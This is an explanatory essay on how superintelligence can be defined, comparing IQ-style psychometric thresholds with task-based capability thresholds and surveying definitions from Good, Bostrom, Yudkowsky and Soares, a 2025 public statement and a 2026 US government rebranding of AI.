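# Defining superintelligence: capability thresholds or psychometric scores

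## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. If it is artificial, it is called artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system built in 2030 will be superintelligent. Before anyone can test whether the prediction came true, they have to decide what observation would show that the system is superintelligent.

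People define superintelligence in two ways. Some use a score on a scale of intelligence, so a system is superintelligent if its IQ is above some large number N. Others use what the system can do, usually compared with someone else, so a system is superintelligent if it can do X better than Y.

Claims of both sorts are already common about the AI systems of 2026, though they concern lower levels of ability. In July, *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported an IQ of 136 for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. The figure came from Tracking AI, an independent site that gives IQ questions to AI models. The site keeps one set of questions unpublished, to lower the chance that they appeared in a model's training data, and no model had scored above 130 on that set before. In November the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), made a claim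 about capability in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*. He listed jobs at which models now beat him: writing short blocks of code, programs for graphics chips, and a web server tuned for speed. He had also given several models the first week's assignment from a course, and only OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed every hidden test.

A reader of the first article learns how GPT-5.6 ranks against people on one type of puzzle, but almost nothing about what work to give it. ETtoday cautioned that the score leaves out factual accuracy, tool use and long-range planning. Hotz's post shows exactly what work to hand over, but it makes the comparison with only one man, and its title generalizes from a few programming jobs to "smarter", a much broader claim.

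### What an IQ score means

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines an intelligence test as one that measures a person's cognitive functioning "in accord with some recognized theory of intelligence". In practice, it is a set of short, varied puzzles. The best-known test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024. Its overall score combines seven parts: Vocabulary, Similarities, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Sequencing and Coding (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). In Block Design, for example, the test taker copies a flat pattern with blocks, and in Coding they quickly turn numbers into symbols.

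A person's points on these puzzles mean little until they are compared with other people's. So between February 2023 and January 2024 the publisher gave the WAIS-5 to 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, chosen to match the United States census in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. These people are the test's norm group, the group with which everyone who takes the test later is compared.

A modern IQ is a deviation IQ, which states how far a person lies from the average of the norm group. If the test taker earns *x* points, the norm group's average is *m*, and its standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) is *s*, then

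$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad \text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

If a test's norm group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 8, someone who scores 62 is 12 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above average. Their IQ is therefore 100 + 15 × 1.5, or 122.5. Publishers use printed tables to convert scores, but the meaning is the same.

The formula also converts a score back into z. Taken at face value, GPT-5.6's 136 means z = (136 − 100)/15 = 2.4. If scores follow the bell curve, about 0.8% of people, or one in 120, score higher. ETtoday's headline claim that the model beats 99% of humans restates this figure. According to Farmer's *Intelligence Quotient* (2020), about 95% of people score between 70 and 130, and most tests don't report scores above 160.

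A score depends on the norm group, so the same answers get a different score when the group changes. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored WAIS-5 takers of every age on the tables for people aged 25 to 34. The oldest, aged 85 to 90, averaged 77.8. On the tables for their own age, which psychologists normally use, the average is 100 by construction. The norm group was also not quite a cross-section of humanity, since the publisher left out people with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric disorders and neurological conditions.

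The date of the norms matters as well. For about a century Americans' scores rose by some three IQ points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so people tend to score higher against old norms than against current ones. Winter and colleagues compared the WAIS-5 with its predecessor and found a slower rise of 1.2 points a decade. "An IQ above N" is therefore incomplete without the test, the reference population and the year of the norms.

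Mike Brock points out in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that a deviation IQ ranks a person relative to others without measuring how much of anything the person has. The scale has no zero, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. He compares it with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Similarly, the step from 130 to 145 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 100 to 115, even though each is one standard deviation.

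Brock also quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and takes the line as an admission that nobody knew what the scores measured. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, instead read Boring as describing what someone would think before learning the research findings.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, even when the tasks look very different. Psychologists call the statistical factor that accounts for these positive correlations *g*, or the general factor. In a varied set of tests, *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's scores, and an overall IQ score estimates it. The cause of the correlations is unknown.

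### Ranks and standards

A driving examiner passes any candidate who can handle the car safely in traffic, regardless of how well the other candidates drive. A class rank, however, depends on how a child compares with the rest of the class. A parent who hears "third out of thirty" still does not know whether the child can solve a quadratic equation.

Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities with tests, have had names for this difference since 1963. A norm-referenced score gives a rank within a population, while a criterion-referenced test measures whether the test taker can do a stated thing to a stated standard. The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the second term, as W. James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by ranking them against earlier trainees, which made sense because places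 were limited. He later took up programmed instruction, in which teachers break a subject into small steps and revise the lessons until practically every student learns it. Nearly everyone then scored near the top, so ranking the students gave teachers no useful information.

Popham uses the example of a test on 250 hard-to-spell words. A pupil who gets 90% of a representative sample right has mastered about 90% of the list. The same pupil may be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spells.

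Strictly, "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" describe interpretations of a score, since one test can support both. In his ASCD essay, Popham imagines a school district that builds a test of three mathematical skills, uses it for several years, and then, without changing the questions, draws up tables that rank new pupils against earlier ones. Similarly, a person's IQ is norm-referenced, but the same IQ test can support a criterion-referenced statement, such as that the person recalled eight digits in order.

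Specialists have not fully agreed on what the "criterion" is. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found two ideas in Glaser's original article, an absolute standard of quality and a description of the behaviour to be tested, and noted that later researchers had stressed one or the other. Popham insists that the criterion is the body of skill or knowledge, whatever the pass mark. NCME uses the term more broadly and counts comparison with a cut score, the point on a scale at which the verdict changes, as one kind of criterion-referenced interpretation. For superintelligence the disagreement hardly matters, because a usable threshold must specify both which tasks count and how well the system must do them.

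An IQ threshold is norm-referenced, while a task threshold is criterion-referenced. "Finds every security flaw in a million lines of code within a day" is a task threshold, and its meaning doesn't depend on how well people do the task. "Finds more flaws than the best human team" combines the two, because it names a task but measures performance against people.

New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*, an extract from his 2011 textbook, allows that a ranking is sometimes the right measure. If a school has five places in an enrichment class and must pick the best mathematicians, "best" is a relative word, so the school needs to compare students with one another. "Exceeds" is also relative, so anyone who uses superintelligence in the ordinary sense has already accepted some comparison with people. The dispute is over whether to make that comparison on a general scale or on particular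 tasks.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks and rarely with IQ tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred chemistry questions with known answers. The score is typically the share of tasks that the system gets right. That share is a criterion-referenced result, which describes the system's performance on those tasks. Comparing the system with people requires a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same benchmark.

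Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly, while undergraduates average 45%, working chemists average 70%, and the best chemist in the study gets 92%. The model scores above both groups' averages but below the best individual, so whether it is above the human level depends on which humans it is compared with. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) therefore advises researchers to state which human population serves as the reference. The advice draws on psychology's history of relying too heavily on participants from rich, educated, Western countries.

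Test conditions can affect the result as much as the choice of people. A chemist with a library and an afternoon to work will do better than the same chemist with thirty seconds per question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and any important difference between the people's test and the model's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

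Common practice falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One report stated a time limit for its human participants, and another stated their screen resolution. The audit covers a single branch of AI testing, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Within that branch, claims that a model has passed "human level" often have no measured human baseline behind them. Where a baseline exists, readers usually cannot tell how much time the participants had or what viewing conditions they worked under.

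### Five tests for a definition

These distinctions suggest five questions to put to any proposed definition of superintelligence.

1. **Does it state what the system can do?** A person who learns that a system meets the definition should be able to name things the system can now do. A bare rank gives no such list. A long list of trivial tasks would give one and still be a poor definition, so the tasks have to be ones that matter.

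2. **Can anyone check it?** Two competent judges who examine the same system should reach the same verdict. For that, somebody must fix the tasks, the people in the comparison and the cut score beforehand; "greatly exceeds" leaves each judge to decide how much is great. Timing counts too. If the only proof is an irreversible act by the system, the check comes too late to be of use.

3. **Does it still discriminate above the human range?** Glaser's trouble with his well-taught students returns here in a sharper form. Once two systems answer every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark cannot separate them, even if one is vastly more able. A definition needs room above the best human performance, or it will mark the point where machines pass people and then go blank.

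4. **Can a system pass it without having the ability?** NCME uses "false positive" for a test taker who meets the standard on paper and does not meet it in truth. Memorised answers are the obvious route for an AI model, and the reason Tracking AI keeps a set of questions unpublished. The opposite error is possible as well: a capable system may fail because the test comes in a format it handles badly.

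5. **Does it suit the purpose?** A philosopher who asks what would follow if a superintelligence existed can work with a definition that nobody could apply to a real machine. A forecaster needs an event that has clearly happened or not happened by a given date. A legislator needs a line that a company can find before it crosses it, and that a court can enforce afterwards.

American law already uses a psychometric threshold. Since 2002 the Supreme Court has read the Constitution to bar the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and the diagnosis rests partly on an IQ roughly two standard deviations below the mean. Professional guidelines call for subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year since the publisher collected the test's norms. For a test with norms sixteen years old, the correction is nearly five points. At the slower drift that Winter and colleagues found in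 2024, it would be about two, and the difference could determine whether a defendant with a score near the threshold can be executed.

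## How the literature defines superintelligence

Writers have been defining superintelligence since 1965, and the best-known definitions all compare a machine with people at intellectual work. Each has up to four parts. The reference group is the people the machine must beat, such as the best individual or a large team. Breadth is the share of fields or tasks in which it must beat them, and margin is how far ahead it must be. A definition may also set conditions, such as a limit on time or cost.

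### The definitions in order

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of a technological singularity to this paper.

Good argued from his definition that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at nearly all activities might still not surpass them at machine design. The comparison with "any man" is also too weak, because large teams design computers. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still design worse computers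 than a company with thousands of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared superintelligence with the cleverest individuals, but he didn't require it to surpass them in everything. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and Bostrom left open whether it would be conscious. The paper argues that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Observers can check that forecast without deciding whether the machine is conscious, but they would need some way to compare its general wisdom with that of humans.

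*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay for the website Edge, gives an intermediate version of the definition, in which a superintelligence "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The word "significant" excludes trivial skills but not invention. Bostrom could therefore say that a superintelligence would by definition be much better than people at inventing, which is close to Good's argument.

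Most later writers use the wording from Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which calls an intellect a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition mentions only "humans" and drops the earlier reference to the best human brains. Read literally, it could set the bar at a typical adult, who is a poor chemist, lawyer and composer. A machine as good as an ordinary professional in every field would greatly exceed that person in almost all of them, yet thousands of specialists would outperform it in their own fields. Bostrom's earlier versions suggest that he had the best people in mind.

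Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. They apply the term to an AI "once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task". This definition sets no minimum margin, so any lead would be enough. Just before it, however, they describe the machines that worry them as "smarter than humanity collectively", a far higher bar than beating each person separately.

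The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public appeal, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. It defines the term only in a paragraph of context, which describes many AI companies' stated goal of building systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 800 prominent people had signed when the organizers released the statement on 22 October, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). That article, published the same day, described the target as AI systems "more intelligent than humans", which omits both the margin and the breadth in the statement's definition.

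### What the authors leave open

The table gives the four parts of each definition. "Open" marks a part that the author did not settle.

| Definition | Reference group | Breadth | Margin | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far"; amount open | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much"; amount open | Open |
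| Bostrom, 2009 | The best human brains | Every significant cognitive domain | "Vastly"; amount open | Open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans; open whether typical or best | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly"; amount open | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Every human; elsewhere, humanity collectively | Almost every mental task | Any lead | Open |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All humans; open whether singly or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly"; amount open | Open |

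These differences can change whether a system counts as superintelligent. A system might narrowly beat every living person at 97 of 100 kinds of intellectual work but lose to a good team at half of them. It would fail Good's definition because it doesn't beat everyone at the other three kinds and because its lead is narrow. It would fail Bostrom's 1998 and 2009 definitions because its lead over the best people is narrow. It could meet his 2014 definition if "humans" means typical adults, whom it would greatly exceed in nearly every field, but not if the word means the best people. It would satisfy the sentence in which Yudkowsky and Soares define the term, but it would not be smarter than humanity collectively. Whether it would meet the 2025 Statement's wording depends on what "significantly" and "all humans" mean.

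"Significantly" is an awkward choice because statisticians use it for a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, even if it is small. If people answer 80% of 10,000 questions correctly and a machine answers 82%, the gap is statistically significant, but few people would call the machine superintelligent on that basis. The drafters presumably meant a large lead, as Bostrom did.

Some people who work on the subject have in mind a much larger lead than these adverbs convey. Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he did not think there was one standard definition. He defines superintelligence as a system that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. He thinks "Einstein, but for everything" undersells it, and compares the gap between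 such a system and humans to the gap between an average human and a mouse or an ant.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number has no unit. The IQ scale has no zero, so "1000x smarter" has no meaning on it. In a single field, the phrase could describe very different machines, such as one that is a thousand times faster, one that is a thousand times cheaper or one that makes a thousandth of the errors.

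None of the six definitions in the table limits the machine's time, cost, or use of tools or many copies of itself. The research group AI Impacts, by contrast, has asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers, without help. A system that writes better legal briefs than any lawyer, but at ten million dollars each, would fail that test and could still meet all six definitions. The price matters a great deal for forecasting wages, but it may hardly matter to someone worried about a single catastrophic plan.

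### No definition uses a test score

None of these definitions includes an IQ or other test score. Good compared intellectual activities, Bostrom compared performance in fields or domains, and the 2025 definitions refer to tasks. Bostrom's 1998 phrase "much smarter" is closest to the everyday idea of a high IQ, but he also listed wisdom and social skills, which none of the seven subtests behind the overall WAIS-5 score is meant to measure. In 2009 he wrote that he meant more than "book-smarts" by intelligence. His 2014 book discusses IQ, for example in estimating how far embryo selection could raise people's scores, but not in its definition of superintelligence.

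Yudkowsky and Soares also describe intelligence by what it does, which is to predict events and steer them. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that predictions can be scored by the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to what turned out to be true. This score needs no norm group, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it to set a threshold for superintelligence.

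All six definitions therefore set capability thresholds, though each does so by comparing AI with people. None specifies the tasks, the people and the cut score precisely enough for anyone to check whether a system meets it.

Eric Drexler objected to this whole family of definitions in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that standard definitions confuse competence, or what a system can do now, with the ability to learn. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she can do little, and they call an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. An AI system can be competent without being able to learn, because developers can train it and then stop it from learning. The definitions in the table would count a machine that outperforms every expert today as superintelligent, even if it could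 never acquire another skill. They would exclude a machine that knows almost nothing but could master any profession in a week, until it had actually done so.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives the outlines.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. Whether it would outperform people depends on conditions that the definitions leave open, such as time limits. An emulation of a mediocre student might still get a mediocre score on an exam with no time limit, but it might do much better on a one-hour exam, where it would have the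 equivalent of six weeks to work.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. For example, a hundred thousand AI agents, each about as able as a good programmer, could divide up a country's government software and check all of it overnight. This form is best at work that splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the limit of this form with a search for one fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel might be only a little quicker than one.

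A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom suggests that the difference between such a machine and us might be like the difference between humans and other animals. A faster chimpanzee, or a million chimpanzees, still could not prove a theorem. One possible example is a machine that grasps a proof with a million interlocking steps as a single idea. According to the summary, a quality superintelligence need not be better or faster at the things people can already do. But most domains of interest consist of those things, so a machine with only this advantage could be superintelligent in quality and still not meet the book's general definition.

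The three forms would excel at different tasks, which Bostrom calls a difference in direct reach. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually create the others. Testing a machine on a fixed set of tasks in one afternoon measures only its direct reach. The summary also notes that speed can be multiplied by ten, but nobody knows what it would mean to multiply quality by ten, or how the speed of even a simple search would change with IQ.

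### Whether a group can be superintelligent

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. He acknowledged that they can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

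In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom allowed that a sufficiently large and well-organized group of people could in principle count as a superintelligence. The change is smaller than it looks, since his 1998 paper had already allowed a superintelligence to be made of networked computers. His 2009 essay falls between the two positions. It recommends better scientific journals, peer review and collaboration tools to raise humanity's collective intelligence, but uses the word "superintelligence" only for an artificial mind.

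Bostrom's 2014 definition compares a superintelligence with "humans" without specifying which humans, and this becomes a problem once groups can count as superintelligent. A large university greatly exceeds a typical adult in virtually every academic field, so on a literal reading it might already be superintelligent. Bostrom avoids this by requiring a collective superintelligence to far outperform any current cognitive system, including existing universities. Groups are then compared with other groups, while the general definition still mentions only "humans". Google DeepMind's 2026 definition removes this mismatch by using large, well-coordinated groups of experts as the standard for every system.

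Size alone would not make a group superintelligent. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organization. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Neither side had data to settle the question, but both explanations imply that the number of scientists, or of AI agents, is a poor guide to what the group can achieve.

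### Chess programs and AGI

A good chess program beats every human player by a wide margin, so it meets any sensible requirement for reference group and margin. It fails on breadth because it can only play chess. A pocket calculator is likewise superhuman only at arithmetic. Building more systems with such narrow skills would not make any one of them a superintelligence. A single system that combined enough of these skills might qualify, depending on how many fields "virtually all" requires.

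Superintelligence differs from AGI mainly in how far it exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a Microsoft announcement, Suleyman (2025) notes that people often see AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and describes superintelligence as going far beyond that, which makes AGI a stage on the way. But "all tasks" is a broader requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". A machine that far exceeded people in 98 fields out of 100 and fell short in two could be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition without being an AGI by this one. This problem doesn't arise if AGI requires human-level performance only at *most* cognitive tasks, as many writers assume.

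### Superintelligence as a brand

Companies have put "superintelligence" in their names and slogans. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft promotes "humanist superintelligence". Here the word names a goal, so it can keep its usual meaning. In 2026 some executives began to use it for AI in general. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* cites a CNBC report that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk replaced "AI" with the term on their third-quarter earnings calls.

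On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" undersold the technology. He called the new name "much more accurate", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, published the same day, pointed out that the term already meant something entirely different.

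A week later he signed an executive order that made the change official across the executive branch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence". The order also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress.

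In the meantime, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines that as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The statute does not specify any group the system must outperform, a range of tasks or a margin. A program that learns to predict which messages are spam and moves them therefore appears to qualify, as does a system that recommends films.

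Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now but creates a terminology problem for organizations that manage AI risks. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old term in legal language and historical records. Giella found both terms in use at federal agencies in December. The Department of Energy, for example, announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

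Without a threshold, the word "superintelligence" covers both a spam filter and a machine that outperforms every scientist alive. By the order's definition, superintelligence arrived decades ago, so it makes no sense to ask when it will arrive. Warnings and bans lose their meaning too. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, the ban would cover machines that far exceed people, but under the order's it would cover nearly all AI, including software that most offices use every day.

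Representative Ted Lieu of California has promised that from 2027 Congress will not use "SI" for artificial intelligence in general. He would reserve it for the most advanced language models, once they reach or come near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". This restores a threshold to the term, but Lieu did not specify how high it is or who would decide that a model had reached it.

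## Why the IQ scale stops near the top of the human range

Meta_C, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, complained that most of the literature on superintelligence never puts a number on it, and asked other users for one. *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?* took the highest recorded IQ to be 228, credited to the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant. The poll offered 200 (double the human average), 250 (above any recorded score), 460 (more than double the record) and 2,280 (ten times the record). Together these four options drew 28% of the vote. The most popular choice, with 41%, was "Other, or the highest maximum theoretical IQ".

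Meta_C conceded that an IQ test written for people probably wouldn't yield anything useful about an AI, but wanted to use IQ as a rough unit, like horsepower. A 500-horsepower engine may not match 500 horses, but the figure still lets people compare engines. Another user, osmarks, called this "a deeply wrong question". A single score works for people because their mental abilities tend to rise together, and osmarks saw no reason to expect the same of machines. Osmarks added that anyone who already had an idea of superintelligence should use that idea instead of looking for an IQ to match it. A third user asked how anyone would tell an entity with an IQ of 300 from one with an IQ of 250 if both solved every task on the test.

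### Ranks in a population that does not exist

The third user's question is hard to answer even for human beings. A deviation IQ is a rank, so any score can be converted into a rarity. If scores follow the bell curve, the share of people above a given score is

$$P(\text{IQ} > 100 + 15z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_z^{\infty} e^{-t^2/2}\, dt$$

For large *z*, the share of people scoring more than *z* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so each equal step up in IQ cuts the share by a larger factor than the last. Raising the threshold from 100 to 115 cuts it from one person in two to one in six, while raising it from 185 to 200 cuts it from one in 137 million to one in 76 billion.

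| IQ | z | About one person in | Expected among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4.0 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 21 million | 390 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 8 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 76 billion | 0.1 |
| 250 | 10 | $10^{23}$ | None |
| 460 | 24 | $10^{127}$ | None |
| 2,280 | 145 | $10^{4589}$ | None |

The rarest score among everyone now alive is therefore about 195. Counting all the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived raises it only to about 200, the lowest number in the poll. We would need about 16 trillion Earths, each as populous as ours, for one person to have an IQ of 250 by rank. That score doesn't correspond to a rank in any real population, unlike the IQ of 136 that ETtoday reported for GPT-5.6.

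These rarities depend on the bell curve, which test publishers build into their conversion tables. Nobody has enough data to check whether ability follows that curve at such extremes, and the tests' highest scores are well below the range where it would matter.

### Where the tests run out

The adult scale in Pearson's *WAIS-5 sample score report with demographically referenced scores* stops at 160, which is already high for a norm group of 2,020 people. The highest IQ one can expect in a group that size is about 149, a score that about one person in 2,020 reaches. The odds are about fifteen to one against the group containing anyone at 160, so the top of the table comes from a fitted curve.

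Publishers can extend the IQ scale to higher scores. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, extended the tables of the Wechsler test for children up to 210 at the request of the National Association for Gifted Children in the United States. By the bell curve, one child in nine trillion would reach 210. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm group had reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores, so Raiford and colleagues checked the new tables on a separate sample of 108 highly gifted children. The extension raised the IQs of about 43% of them, but the highest overall IQ rose only from 156 to 162, which left no child in the sample in the top 48 points of the scale.

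The extended tables also show test takers running out of questions. On Block Design, the pattern-copying task, the ordinary tables stop at three standard deviations above the average for the child's age. A child who has just turned six reaches that level with about 40 of the 58 points, but a child who has just turned eleven needs 52, which leaves only six points to measure any higher ability. Adults can run out of questions too. An examiner normally stops a subtest after a run of wrong answers, but Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* says that gifted adults often reach that point late "or not at all". If they never reach it, their score is only a lower bound on their ability.

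Writing harder questions is not enough to extend the scale, because a publisher measures a question's difficulty by seeing who can answer it. If nobody among 2,020 people solves a new puzzle, the publisher can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one person in 670 would solve it. The true figure could be one in ten thousand or one in a billion, or the answer key might be wrong. To calibrate questions that separate an IQ of 180 from one of 190, the publisher would need people at both levels. The bell curve implies that about eight people alive are above 190, including infants and speakers of every language, and finding them would require the test the publisher is trying to build.

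### Mental age and the record of 228

The highest deviation IQ among people alive today should be about 195. The record of 228 is a ratio IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A deviation IQ of 228 would occur in one person in 140 quadrillion, which is over a million times the number of people who have ever lived.

The early IQ was a ratio. Lewis Terman of Stanford adapted the French psychologist Alfred Binet's test and, as OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence* recounts, gave it to thousands of children to find the average score at each age. A child's mental age was the age at which the average child scored as well, and

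$$\text{ratio IQ} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{actual age}}$$

Under the older scoring method, a six-year-old who scored like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. By the usual account, vos Savant took such a test at ten and scored like someone aged 22 years and 10 months, which gives 228. This method measures how far ahead of their age a child is, and very high values are much easier to reach than on the modern scale. Meta_C also mentioned William Sidis, an American child prodigy "said to have" an IQ between 250 and 300, and admitted that the method behind that figure differed from today's.

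The ratio of mental age to actual age stops making sense in adults because test performance stops rising with age. A forty-year-old who scores as well as an average twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Someone who scores above the average for every age has no mental age, so the formula can't assign an IQ to a brilliant adult or a superintelligence.

The poll's two largest options are IQs of 460 and 2,280. On the ratio scale, which produced the record, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 460 performs like an average 46-year-old. That is ordinary adult performance, a low bar for a superintelligence. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 2,280 performs like an average person of 228, an age nobody has reached. Read as deviation IQs, the two numbers imply the absurd rarities in the table. The poll's record comes from the ratio scale, but it sounds like a measure of adult intelligence only when read as a deviation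 IQ.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Better tests and a larger population would not settle what "ten times" means. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argued that psychologists had never shown that one level of a mental ability can be a multiple of another.

A quantity, in his sense, has amounts that are made up of smaller amounts. A three-metre rod is as long as a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod laid end to end, in either order. Ratios come from this structure, since one length is twice another if it consists of two parts that each equal the other. Not every attribute has this structure, so the claim that a particular attribute does is a hypothesis that evidence could refute. The evidence can be indirect. Physicists have good reasons to treat temperature as a quantity, even though nobody can lay two temperatures end to end.

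Anyone who wants to measure an attribute must first find out whether it is a quantity, which Michell calls the scientific task, and then build an instrument that estimates its amounts. He accuses psychologists of skipping the first step. Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor of ability in 1904, did test his theory, but his tests concerned how many abilities lay behind people's scores and could not show whether those abilities were quantities.

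In 1940 a British scientific committee reported on attempts to measure sensations such as loudness. Its members from outside psychology agreed that these attempts were not measurement, since nobody had shown that sensations can be added. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had examined, responded in 1946 by defining measurement more loosely, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. IQ testing meets this definition because it assigns scores according to a rule. Michell later looked at 44 books in a university psychology library and found that 39 gave a definition of this form and none gave anything like the physicists' definition.

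He also explained what a real test might involve. Suppose a listener hears six sounds of different loudness and judges that the gap between the first and second equals the gap between the fourth and fifth, and that the gap between the second and third equals the gap between the fifth and sixth. If gaps in loudness add like distances, the listener must also judge the gap from first to third equal to the gap from fourth to sixth. Listeners might judge otherwise, which would count against the hypothesis. Psychologists had methods for testing such claims from the 1960s on, but by 1997 few had used them.

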